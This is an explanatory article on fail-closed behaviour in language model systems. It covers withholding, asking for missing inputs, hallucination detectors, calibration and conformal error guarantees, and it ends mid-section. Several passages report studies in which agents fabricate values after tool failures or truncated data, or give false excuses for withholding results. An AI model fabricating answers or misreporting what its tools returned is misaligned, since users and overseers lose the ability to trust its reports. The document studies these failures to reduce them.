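# Fail-closed behaviour in language models: withholding, asking for missing inputs or offering a limited answer instead of fabricating one

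## What does it mean for a language model to fail closed?

A language model system fails closed if it releases an answer only after a check has succeeded. Otherwise it withholds the answer, asks for what is missing, or offers something narrower that it can support. The system includes both the model and the software around it, such as a search engine, a calculator or code that inspects a draft before the user sees it. Failing closed is meant to prevent fabrications, more commonly called hallucinations, which are definite statements presented as fact that are false or have no support in what the system knows or what the user supplied. A large language model is trained on a very large body of writing to continue text, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. The resulting chatbot will produce an answer to almost anything a user types, and some of those answers are fabrications.

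Language models need a check because of how they generate text. At each step, a model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it, and runs the model again. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that has completed only its first stage of training a "next token predictor". Later training changes which tokens are likely but doesn't change this procedure. No step compares the finished sentence with a source, so the model generates the date of an imaginary treaty in the same way as the date of a real one, with the same grammar and usually the same assured tone.

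A model's wording sometimes shows its uncertainty, but not reliably. Wen, Yao and colleagues' survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) cites earlier work in which models tended not to express uncertainty even when their answers were wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often filled in missing details and gave a definite final answer even when the written steps expressed doubt. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. *VReAct* (2026) reports a similar failure in an agent, a model that gathers information over several steps. On harder questions, the agent settled on a plausible but unsupported name partway through and returned a fluent answer without indicating the gap in the evidence. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) warns that even when a model's text contains signs of guessing, readers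 may find them hard to recognise or interpret. Evidence that an answer is supported must therefore come from something other than its wording.

### Doors and permissions

The vocabulary comes from engineering. An electric lock has to end up in some position when the power goes out. A lock that releases fails open, and a lock that holds fails closed. Which is better depends on what the door is for: people must be able to leave a burning building, and thieves must not be able to enter a vault by cutting a cable. (The word "fail-safe" causes some confusion here. For a fire exit the safe failure is the open one, while writers on computer security nearly always mean the closed one.)

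Software can also fail open or closed. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, describes products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state when a more secure one is available, for instance by applying the most permissive access rules.

A classic statement of failing closed is the principle of "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited the idea to E. Glaser ten years earlier. Under this principle, nobody has access by default, and the protection scheme identifies the conditions that grant it. The alternative is to list the conditions for refusing access and allow everything else. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design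 Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and people inside may use only in an emergency.

Their argument for the principle was that designers make mistakes. In any large system they will give some objects too little thought, and it is safer to deny access to an overlooked object than to allow it. A bug in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to cause a refusal, which someone notices quickly, whereas a bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed for as long as everyone behaves normally. A companion principle on the same list, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Without it, the default protects only the routes that somebody remembered to guard.

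In the design of reliable computers, the related term "fail-silent" describes a system that delivers either correct service or none. This is a stronger property than failing closed because it requires any output to be correct. A fail-closed default is only a rule about when to release output, so a system with a poor check can follow the rule perfectly and still release wrong answers.

A language model system fails closed if it releases an answer only when a check has succeeded. Under a fail-open rule, the system releases the answer unless something stops it. This includes designs in which the model answers first and a detector then tries to catch fabrications. The two rules can look identical while the check is working, since both release the answer after a clear pass and withhold it after a clear fail. When there is no verdict, for example because the search engine times out or nobody wrote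 a check for that kind of question, only the fail-open system answers.

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument applies only partly to language models. A user can see when an answer is missing, but can't tell an invented figure from a real one by looking at it. However, a person locked out of a file in 1975 generally knew that they were entitled to it and complained, whereas someone turned away by a chatbot often doesn't know whether it could have answered. Needless refusals, where the system could have answered correctly, may therefore go unreported too, and a developer who wants to know how common they are has to count them.

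### Why an answer may be unavailable

The simplest reason for a model to fail closed is that it does not know the answer. Its training data may never have contained the fact, or contained it too rarely for the model to reproduce it, or the fact may have changed since (Kirichenko and colleagues call such questions "stale"). *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) tests this with paired questions that differ in a single slot, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The paper classes the second question as beyond the model's knowledge, but someone who knew that the novel was invented could equally say that the question rests on a false premise. A model that has not encountered a title cannot tell from that alone whether the book is obscure or imaginary, so which of the two reasons applies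 depends partly on who is classifying the question.

Other questions lack an input. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A better model would not help, because the weight is not in any training data. Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. In an example from Itai and colleagues, a user asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, but there are two films of that name, from 1967 and 2006. Mathematics offers clearer cases, because anyone can verify why a problem has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses a collection of problems whose creators made them unanswerable by deleting key information, making it ambiguous, imposing unrealistic conditions, introducing unrelated objects or removing the question.

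A false premise is different because the system may know everything it needs. Asked why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, it can correct the premise by saying that he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. Other questions are ones nobody can answer, such as what Shakespeare was doing in the late 1580s. Kirichenko and colleagues separate these from questions with missing context by asking whether further details from the user would help, as the dog's weight does with the dose. They also put subjective questions in a separate category because the answers depend on whose viewpoint one takes.

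The last reason applies only to systems with a gate. The model may have the right answer while the system cannot confirm it. Suppose a model recalls the page on which a sentence appears in a particular edition of a novel, but the system has no copy of that edition. A strict fail-closed system withholds the page number even if it is correct, which is a real drawback of the rule. The six categories in *AbstentionBench* do not cover this case because they describe what is wrong with a question, not what a given system can check. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly criticises existing benchmarks for classifying questions in a way that stays the same for every model, without identifying why a particular model cannot answer them. The reason matters to anyone building such a system because connecting a search engine will make many unknown or uncheckable answers available, but it will not supply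 information missing from the question, such as the dog's weight.

A gate has to establish whether an answer is computable and whether it is verifiable. An answer is *computable* if the inputs supplied determine it and the system has a procedure that reaches it. The inputs do not determine the answer if two situations both fit the request but have different answers, such as a 10 kg dog and a 30 kg dog. This sense of "computable" depends on the particular system and is narrower than the mathematical one, which requires only that an algorithm exist in principle. An answer is *verifiable* if the system can confirm it before release, using evidence or a procedure available to it. An answer can be verifiable without being computable. For example, a system may have no practical way to find the prime factors of a very long number, but it can check a guessed pair of primes with one multiplication.

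### One request, three responses

Suppose that a user asks for the monthly payment on a £12,000 loan at 6% a year, and says nothing about how long the loan runs. The standard formula for equal monthly repayments is

$$M = \frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

where $P$ is the sum borrowed, $r$ the monthly interest rate and $n$ the number of payments. The user has supplied $P = 12{,}000$ and, dividing 6% by twelve, $r = 0.005$. There is no $n$. A three-year loan and a five-year loan both fit the request and have different payments, so the answer is not computable from what the user gave.

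If a user asks for the monthly payment on a loan without saying how long it runs, a fail-closed system can withhold, replying that it cannot work out the payment. This is true but not much use unless the reply also includes what information is missing. The system can instead ask how many years the loan runs, which takes one more message from the user, and then calculate the payment. Or it can give conditional figures, in this case about £365 a month over three years and about £232 over five. Conditional figures are an example of a bounded alternative, a narrower response that the system can support. Each figure is definite, and anyone with the formula can check it.

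The user also didn't say whether the 6% already includes compounding. Some lenders quote it that way, as an effective annual rate, which would make both payments a little under £1 lower. A system that stopped for every unstated convention would be too tedious to use. It is reasonable to stop for the missing term, because the choice between three and five years changes the payment by £133 a month, and to cover the smaller difference by saying "about".

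By contrast, a system might simply reply that the monthly payment will be £232. That is correct for sixty monthly payments, but the user never gave that number and the reply doesn't mention the assumption. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes treating such errors as answers to a different question from the one the user asked, with the model inventing the missing detail. That description fits the loan well. Recomputing the payment over sixty months would give £231.99 and appear to confirm the figure, so a check for this fabrication has to test whether the user's inputs determine the answer at all. If the error went uncaught, a borrower with a three-year loan would budget £133 a month too little.

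Abstention is the general term for declining to give a definite answer because the system lacks grounds for one. Researchers define its limits differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that doesn't answer directly, including one that adds caveats or answers only part of the question. All three of the acceptable replies about the loan could therefore qualify. Wen and colleagues also allow partial abstention, but they treat ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. Two studies can therefore report different abstention rates for the same set of replies.

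### Refusing for other reasons

Chatbots also decline requests they could fulfil. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, define *safety refusal* as declining a harmful or disallowed request for safety reasons, even when the model is capable of complying. They reserve *abstention* for cases in which the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. The two can be hard to tell apart in a model's written response. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched requests from templates to isolate the difference. One template is a request for help finding someone's phone number, which doesn't exist if the person is fictional but may be private, and so objectionable to share, if the person is real.

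A rough test is to ask whether the system would answer if it had all the relevant knowledge and inputs. A system that abstained because inputs were missing would then answer, but one that refused to explain how to pick a front-door lock, an example from Itai and colleagues, would still refuse. Some frameworks nevertheless cover both cases with a single rule. In the one Wen and colleagues propose, the system abstains if any of three scores falls below its threshold: whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the request and response accord with human values. A low score for answerability or confidence indicates a lack of grounds for an answer. A low score for values does not, since an entirely correct answer can receive one. The term "fail-closed" is also used for refusals based on values. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment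 for Large Language Models*, apply it to models that keep refusing harmful requests even when part of the refusal mechanism has failed.

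## How does a fail-closed default differ from catching hallucinations as exceptions?

The main alternative to failing closed is to let the model answer every question and check for fabrications afterwards. This is called a hallucination exception path, after exceptions in programming, which are unusual events that interrupt a program and hand control to a separate routine.

A system that catches hallucinations as exceptions answers by default. A detector, which can be another model or ordinary code, scores how likely the answer is to be a fabrication. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the answer, sends it back for rewriting or attaches a warning. Otherwise the user gets the answer as written. Some products display text while the model is still producing it, so a user may read a fabrication before the detector has scored it.

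In a fail-closed system the model may also write a draft, but the draft reaches the user only if a gate reports success. Otherwise the user gets another reply, such as a question or a refusal, which the developer has to design as carefully as the answers. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes such a system for questions about company databases. One component must either match the request to a question the database can answer or report that it cannot, which makes refusal "a first-class outcome instead of an error path". After a match, the system states the question in ordinary language and computes the figure only after the user agrees. If the request is incomplete, the system asks for the missing piece, and if the conversation isn't making progress, it lists the nearest questions it can answer.

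In *VReAct*, refusal was not an ordinary outcome for agents running without verification, and none of their runs ended in one. Some runs stopped without an answer, but only because they hit a limit on the number of steps. With verification gates in place, every run ended in a decision with a recorded cause.

The two designs can still release exactly the same answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, write the release rule for a scored answer as

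$$A_\tau(x) = \mathbb{I}\{r(x) \le \tau\}$$

where $r(x)$ is the risk score for the answer to question $x$, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $A_\tau(x)$ is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. An exception path blocks the answer if $r(x) > \tau$. As long as $r(x)$ is a number, exactly one of these conditions holds, so with the same score and threshold it makes no difference which one the programmer writes.

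The difference matters when an answer has no score. Many programming languages can represent a missing number as a special value, "not a number", and any test of whether that value is above or below a threshold comes out false. A system that catches hallucinations as exceptions then releases the answer because the test didn't flag it, while a fail-closed system withholds it because it didn't pass the test.

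### When the check gives no verdict

Checks fail to return verdicts for ordinary reasons. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to coding assistants, blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, cannot be reached, replies in an unreadable format or returns a decision that is not one of the permitted options. It does so because a leak is irreversible, whereas a false alarm merely inconveniences the developer. That argument applies well to questions about drug doses but less well to trivia questions, where a wrong answer does little harm.

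A detector can also break without anyone noticing. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies systems that fetch documents and have a model answer from them. It reports five training runs of a detector at each of two model sizes, and one run at each size produced no usable output. One of the failed detectors returned empty text on all 20 examples inspected, although its training loss had resembled that of the successful runs. Software that treats an empty reply as "no fabrications found" would release every answer.

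If nobody has written a check for a category of questions, withholding the answers makes that gap visible but may also make the product useless for those questions.

Unfamiliar kinds of error are harder to deal with because the detector usually returns a score, but a misleading one. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare numerical representations of texts' meaning. These detectors wrongly flagged 0% of good answers in a test with artificial hallucinations, but 50 to 100% in tests with hallucinations that models had produced. GPT-4, acting as a judge, wrongly flagged 7%. In *HalluPeer* (2026), Lin, Yao and colleagues tried four existing detectors on reviews of scientific papers, and none did much better than chance at identifying which reviews contained fabricated claims.

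The default makes no difference when a check passes a fabrication with high confidence, but changing what the check looks for can help. A detector that searches for known signs of fabrication will pass a fabrication that lacks them. A gate that requires positive support, such as a passage stating the claim, will withhold that fabrication, along with any true answer that lacks such support. Even these gates miss some errors. In *VReAct*, some wrong answers passed every gate and were rejected only by a language model acting as judge, for instance because the evidence concerned a different entity.

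### A worked example

All figures in this example are assumed. A service receives 1,000 questions. It has no means of answering 300 of them, and the model fabricates an answer to each. The model answers the other 700 correctly. A detector times out on 2% of the fabrications and 2% of the correct answers. Among the answers it scores, it catches 80% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers.

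The detector therefore scores 294 fabrications and misses about 59 of them. It also scores 686 good answers and wrongly flags about 34. The timeouts leave another 6 fabrications and 14 good answers without a verdict, and the default determines what happens to those. In the last row of the table, a gate that requires positive support replaces the detector. It passes 85% of answerable questions and 2% of unanswerable ones, and these rates already include any timeouts.

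| Design | Fabrications released | Good answers withheld | Fabrications as a share of answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, timeouts pass | 65 | 34 | 8.9% |
| Detector, timeouts block | 59 | 48 | 8.3% |
| Gate requiring positive support | 6 | 105 | 1.0% |

Blocking the timeouts stops 6 fabrications but loses 14 good answers, which is worthwhile only if a fabrication does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a lost answer. The gate stops another 53 fabrications and loses another 57 good answers, or about 1.1 good answers per fabrication. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from requiring support rather than from the timeout rule. The rule would matter more if timeouts were more common or occurred mainly on fabrications.

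The trade-off also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If only 50 of the 1,000 were, the detector that lets answers through when it times out would release about 11 fabrications and lose 47 good answers, while the gate would release 1 and lose about 143. Moving to the gate would then lose almost ten more good answers for each extra fabrication it stopped. That may be acceptable for a pharmacy but probably isn't for a search engine.

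### How good are the detectors?

Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) defines it as how well a detector ranks hallucinations above truthful answers, from 0.5 for no signal to 1.0 for a perfect ranking. For a check with only a yes-or-no result, AUROC is the average of the share of fabrications it catches and the share of good answers it passes. By that measure, the detector in the worked example scores 0.875 and the gate scores 0.915. The example therefore assumes a better check as well as a different default. Most detectors in recent tests score below both.

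Some detectors check whether a model's answers to the same question agree. SelfCheckGPT, the best-known of these, has the model answer several times and tests whether the extra answers contradict the original. The idea is that a model that doesn't know a fact will often invent a different version each time. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for logical contradictions averaged between 0.63 and 0.74 on question answering, depending on the model. In *BEACON* (2026), the best approximation of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.58, while a combination of 31 signals scored 0.82.

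**Semantic entropy** also uses repeated answers but measures how widely their meanings are spread. The software groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. In the simplest version it then calculates

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If they split six, three and one, it is about 0.90, using natural logarithms. Testing a variant of the method, Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy levelled off at around ten samples. Ten answers per question is a substantial cost, and slow checks are the ones that time out.

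Results for semantic entropy vary widely. Phillips and colleagues measured 0.75 to 0.88 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, while Li and colleagues found averages of 0.59 to 0.66 across their question-answering datasets. Some of the gap may come from the tasks, since the lower averages include multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage.

Both methods can miss an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that the model repeated across 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, these detectors will miss a growing share of errors as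 models improve. Adding a second model helps because different models seldom repeat the same mistake. A classifier trained on the internal states of both models scored 0.79 to 0.93 on repeated errors in the same paper.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. Phillips and colleagues set thresholds for a chosen error rate among released answers. For one model answering biomedical questions, no entropy-based method could bring that rate below 15% while still answering a useful share of the questions, because many wrong answers scored as low as right ones. Long answers present a further problem. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was roughly 30% lower on fabrications that followed directly from an earlier one than on the first in the series. The later fabrications were also almost four times as numerous.

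**Claim checking against sources** doesn't rely on the model's consistency. A checker decides whether a document supports a claim. On LLM-AggreFact, a set of human-labelled claims, *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.4% for the specialised checker MiniCheck-7B, 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.9% for GPT-4o. These figures are balanced accuracy, the same average of two shares as above, so they compare directly with the 87.5% assumed for the detector in the worked example. *GauntletScore* (2026) warns that a headline accuracy can hide how many unsupported claims a checker catches. A checker that catches 95% of unsupported claims and passes 60% of supported ones has the same balanced accuracy as one that catches 60% and passes 95%, but only the first would make a good gate.

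Newer checkers do better on material like their training data. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, compared several on 2,700 answers written from supplied documents. A small version of MiniCheck scored an AUROC of 0.66. LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words, scored 0.86, and combining it with a classifier that reads another model's internal states gave 0.92. But about 35% of those answers contained unsupported material. On answers from two models where the share was near 10%, the classifier's F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of fabrications it catches, fell from about 0.76 to 0.40. When fabrications are rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms. In the worked example, with 50 fabrications among 1,000 answers, even that detector would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

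A detector can also penalise abstention. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, whose answers were audited with a purpose-built detector, Lynx-70B. Only 36 to 57% of the detector's flags were correct, and it marked refusals and incomplete answers as failures. An exception path that rewrites whatever such a detector flags could turn an honest "I don't know" into an answer.

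### When a tool fails quietly

Programs often contain silent fallbacks, which substitute a default value when a step fails and don't report the failure. Agents built on language models can do the same without being programmed to. For example, when a database query returns nothing usable, the model may supply a plausible value.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this by forcing Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that always returned an unusable result. The questions concerned fictional data, such as bank balances and stock levels, so the model had no other way to find the answer. Under typical instructions, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, meaning they gave a value the tool had not supplied or a false excuse for withholding one. The rate was zero when the tool's reply carried an error status, and 45.3% when the status was "ok" but the value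 had been redacted.

None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined told the model what to do when a tool fails. Adding an instruction to begin each answer with a line declaring the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" cut the dishonest rate to 0.87%. The model fabricated in nearly half of the responses that omitted the line. Software can therefore release an answer only if the line reads "OK" and treat a missing line as a failure. This check still depends on the model, which writes the line itself. Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the study does not measure how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data. Sethi and colleagues also suggest converting unusable results into explicit errors before they reach the model, which would not depend on the model's judgement.

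Incomplete data is harder to recognise than missing data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and introduced faults. Between 6 and 26% of runs ended in fabrication, depending on the agent. When the data was truncated but plausible, the average was 38%. One agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Replacing the partial data with an explicit denial at the same point in the task cut fabrication from 35% to 16%. Telling agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, but not with truncated data, because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing.

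### The case for answering first

In the worked example, an exception path answers 73% of questions if it releases answers when the check times out, compared with 60% for the gate. It is also easy to add to an existing product, because many detectors need only the finished text and any source documents. The classifier that Rathmayr and colleagues built works without access to the answering model's internals and takes between 60 and 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre processor. An exception path also doesn't require working out in advance which questions the system can answer.

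Catching hallucinations as exceptions can increase the number of correct answers. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared an agent's final answer with the tool outputs, recalculated simple totals, and sent suspect answers back for one revision. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, while correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An early version that only asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The improvement with revision is good evidence for letting agents try to repair suspect answers before withholding them, since a system that withheld them all immediately would not have benefited from second attempts.

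The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication was most common. It cut the rate only from 38% to 32%, and in 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because it started work only after an error had appeared and truncated data produces no error. The worked example left out this situation, in which missing verdicts are concentrated on the cases most likely to go wrong. A fail-closed rule would have withheld those answers until some check had succeeded, but it would still have needed the right check. The false revenue total matched the rows the agent had received, so a gate that compared the answer with those rows would have passed it. The gate would have had to confirm that the rows were complete, for example by comparing their number with a separate count from the database.

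Strict checks can also block far more than the 15% of good answers assumed in the example. *VERITYGATE* (2026) put each claim in a model's summary of structured data through four checks. Before any repair, only 20 to 26% of a small model's claims passed all four. Almost all the claims that still failed after one round of repair broke the same check's rules about types of claim, so a single strict check can account for most of what a fail-closed system withholds.

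## How sure must a system be before it answers, and who decides?

A gate that demanded certainty would release almost nothing, because few answers outside mathematics are certain. How sure a system should be depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns, on average,

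$$p - (1-p)L$$

points. Answering beats abstaining only if this is above zero, which means

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

where $t$ is the correctness threshold.

If the penalty for an error is 3 points, the threshold is 0.75. An answer with a 0.8 chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points on average, so the system should give it. At 0.7 the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the system should abstain. The threshold rises to 0.9 with a penalty of 9 points and 0.99 with a penalty of 99. With no penalty it is zero, so any guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe an equivalent scheme that is easier to explain to test-takers. Errors earn nothing and abstaining earns $t$. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit, a test-taker should guess only when more than 75% sure.

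The same formula gives the break-even of 2.3 for blocking timeouts in the earlier example, where each unscored answer had a 0.7 chance of being right.

C. K. Chow worked out when pattern-recognition machines, such as those that read printed characters, should use a "reject option" and hand an unclear input to a person instead of classifying it. In the best-known form of his rule, published in 1970, the machine should reject an input whenever the probability that its best guess is correct falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful errors are compared with rejections. No other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of inputs. The proof assumes that the true probabilities are available, which isn't the case for a language model, and most of the difficulty in applying Chow's rule lies in estimating them.

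### Where the probability comes from

The confidence score that needs the least extra computation comes from the model's own token probabilities, which it produces anyway. Software can combine the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer into one number, usually some form of average so that long answers don't score badly just for being long. This number measures how likely the wording was, not how likely the claim is to be true, so a popular misconception can score higher than a correct answer in unusual words. Some companies also withhold these probabilities from customers. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could not use them for two of the three models in their main comparison.

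Agreement between repeated answers, the basis of semantic entropy, can be used to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, but an error the model repeats will also score highly. Asking the model how confident it is is simpler, but the model generates that figure in the same way as the answer. Developers with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal states and predicts whether the answer is correct, but this requires many labelled examples.

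Each of these numbers can stand in for $p$ only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence turn out right about 80% of the time. Suppose that each error loses 3 points and a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time. The gate releases all of these answers because their expected score appears to be 0.6 points each, but they actually lose 0.6 points each on average. An underconfident model that assigns 60% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time would abstain and forgo an average of 0.6 points a question.

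Researchers often measure the mismatch by *expected calibration error*. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighting them by group size. Zong and colleagues measured it on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, for the answers in which each model stated the most confidence. The error was 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.56 for Llama 3 8B. Only 43% of these Llama answers were right, so claiming 99% confidence in every one would produce about the same error. Training may be part of the cause, as Zong and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback amplified overconfident language.

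A developer can often repair calibration by looking up how often past answers with a given score were right, and reporting that frequency instead. This rescaling doesn't help a system tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a gate using that confidence could only release every answer or none. For a gate to select answers usefully, the score must also be higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones.

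### Turning a score into a guarantee

If a score separates right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, a developer can control errors without knowing the true probabilities. The developer sets aside some questions with known answers, runs the system on them, and counts the errors that each possible threshold would have let through. But a threshold that did well on a few hundred questions may have done so partly by luck, and may do worse on the next few hundred.

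*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) brought one solution to language models. Conformal methods use a calibration set to give guarantees without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution. In this case the model answers a question several times and then judges how similar its own answers are, which yields a confidence score. In the notation of *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024), the system abstains if the score $g(X)$ for question $X$ is below a threshold $\lambda$. The standard recipe, conformal risk control, then picks the lowest $\lambda$ for which

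$$\frac{E(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration questions, $E(\lambda)$ is the number of them that would get a wrong answer, and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the developer will tolerate. The added 1 treats the next, unseen question as if it were an error. With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers.

In the 2024 experiments, the method kept errors within the chosen limit on several question sets. It abstained much less than methods based on token probabilities on one set with long responses, and performed about as well as they did on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

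This recipe limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If a system answered 100 questions out of 1,000 and got 40 of them wrong, its error rate would be 4% by this count, even though 40% of its answers would be wrong. For a fail-closed system, the second figure, called the selective risk, is usually the one to control.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) presents a method that directly controls the error rate among the answers a system releases. The method takes any uncertainty score and a list of candidate thresholds. For each threshold, it counts how many calibration answers the system would release and how many of those are wrong. From these counts it computes an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. It then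 picks the loosest threshold whose bound is at or below the error limit $\alpha$, so that the system answers as many questions as the limit allows.

Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of released answers to be wrong, with 95% confidence. One threshold releases 400 calibration answers, of which 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 2.5% and the exact Clopper-Pearson bound is 4.2%, so this threshold passes. A looser threshold releases 600 answers, of which 27 are wrong. Its observed error rate of 4.5% is also within the limit, but its bound is 6.2%, so it fails. Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler, more cautious bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. Under that bound, even the first threshold would fail, at 8.6%.

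Testing many thresholds weakens the guarantee, because each test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof handles this by fixing the list of thresholds in advance and dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. With 20 candidates, the bound for the first threshold above rises from 4.2% to 5.6%, so that threshold no longer passes. It would pass only with 8 or fewer errors in its 400 answers. The paper's step-by-step algorithm omits the division, so a developer who copied it would not get the theorem's guarantee. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also scans many thresholds without dividing the chance of failure, but it explicitly disclaims an overall guarantee. *COIN* (2025), which used the Clopper–Pearson bound a year earlier, relies on the error rate typically rising as the threshold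 loosens.

The 5% chance of failure is the chance that a valid guarantee does not hold because the sample of calibration questions happened to be unrepresentative. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore compares threshold-setting rules on their stability across calibration samples as well as their average error.

Certifying a strict error limit takes a lot of data. Even for a single threshold, certifying an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 released calibration answers with no errors, and certifying 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. When no threshold passes, Dong and Shinnou's algorithm reports that the risk level is unattainable. A system that then declines every question is failing closed. The biomedical results of Phillips and colleagues suggest that this could easily happen in practice. Dong and Shinnou report that, in their own tests on seven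 models, the method kept errors within the chosen limits while still answering a good share of questions.

A system can keep its average error rate within a limit and still break the rule for $t$. Suppose that each error loses 3 points and the developer therefore tolerates a 25% error rate. The gate has 80 answers that are each 95% likely to be right and 20 that are each only 30% likely. Releasing all of them gives an expected error rate of 18%, which is within the limit. But each of the 20 weak answers loses 1.8 points on average, and together they cut the expected total from 64 points to 28. A method that picks the lowest threshold that meets the limit will release them, because the strong answers keep the average error rate low enough. A developer who cares about each answer should also check the error rate among the answers closest to the threshold.

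### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which means the calibration questions and the ones users later ask must be as alike as if someone had shuffled them together and split them at random. Dong and Shinnou write that the two sets must have the same distribution, and that the model and its sampling settings must stay fixed. After a model update, even to a better model, the guarantee no longer applies until somebody repeats the calibration.

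Users also change what they ask. In the earlier worked example, 1.0% of the answers the gate released were fabrications. If 700 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable instead of 300, the gate would still pass each kind of question at the same rate, but it would release 14 fabrications among 269 answers, or 5.2%. Such a shift could happen unnoticed when a product becomes popular with a new group of users, or when a news event prompts questions about things the model has never encountered. The obvious precaution is to keep labelling a random sample of recent questions and recalibrate when the error rate moves, which costs money for as long as the system runs.

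Even without any shift, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. People who ask mainly about obscure subjects may see far more errors than those who ask about famous ones. The guarantee also covers only errors that the calibration labels record, so if a language model grades the calibration answers and marks some wrong ones as correct, the bound will be too low.

### Announcing the stakes in the prompt

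The methods so far apply the threshold in software, after the model has answered. Zong and colleagues instead put the payoffs in the prompt and left the decision to the model. In their main set-up, the prompt offers 1 point for a correct answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 0.4 for "I don't know". When abstaining earns points, the threshold formula becomes

$$t = \frac{L+\gamma}{1+L}$$

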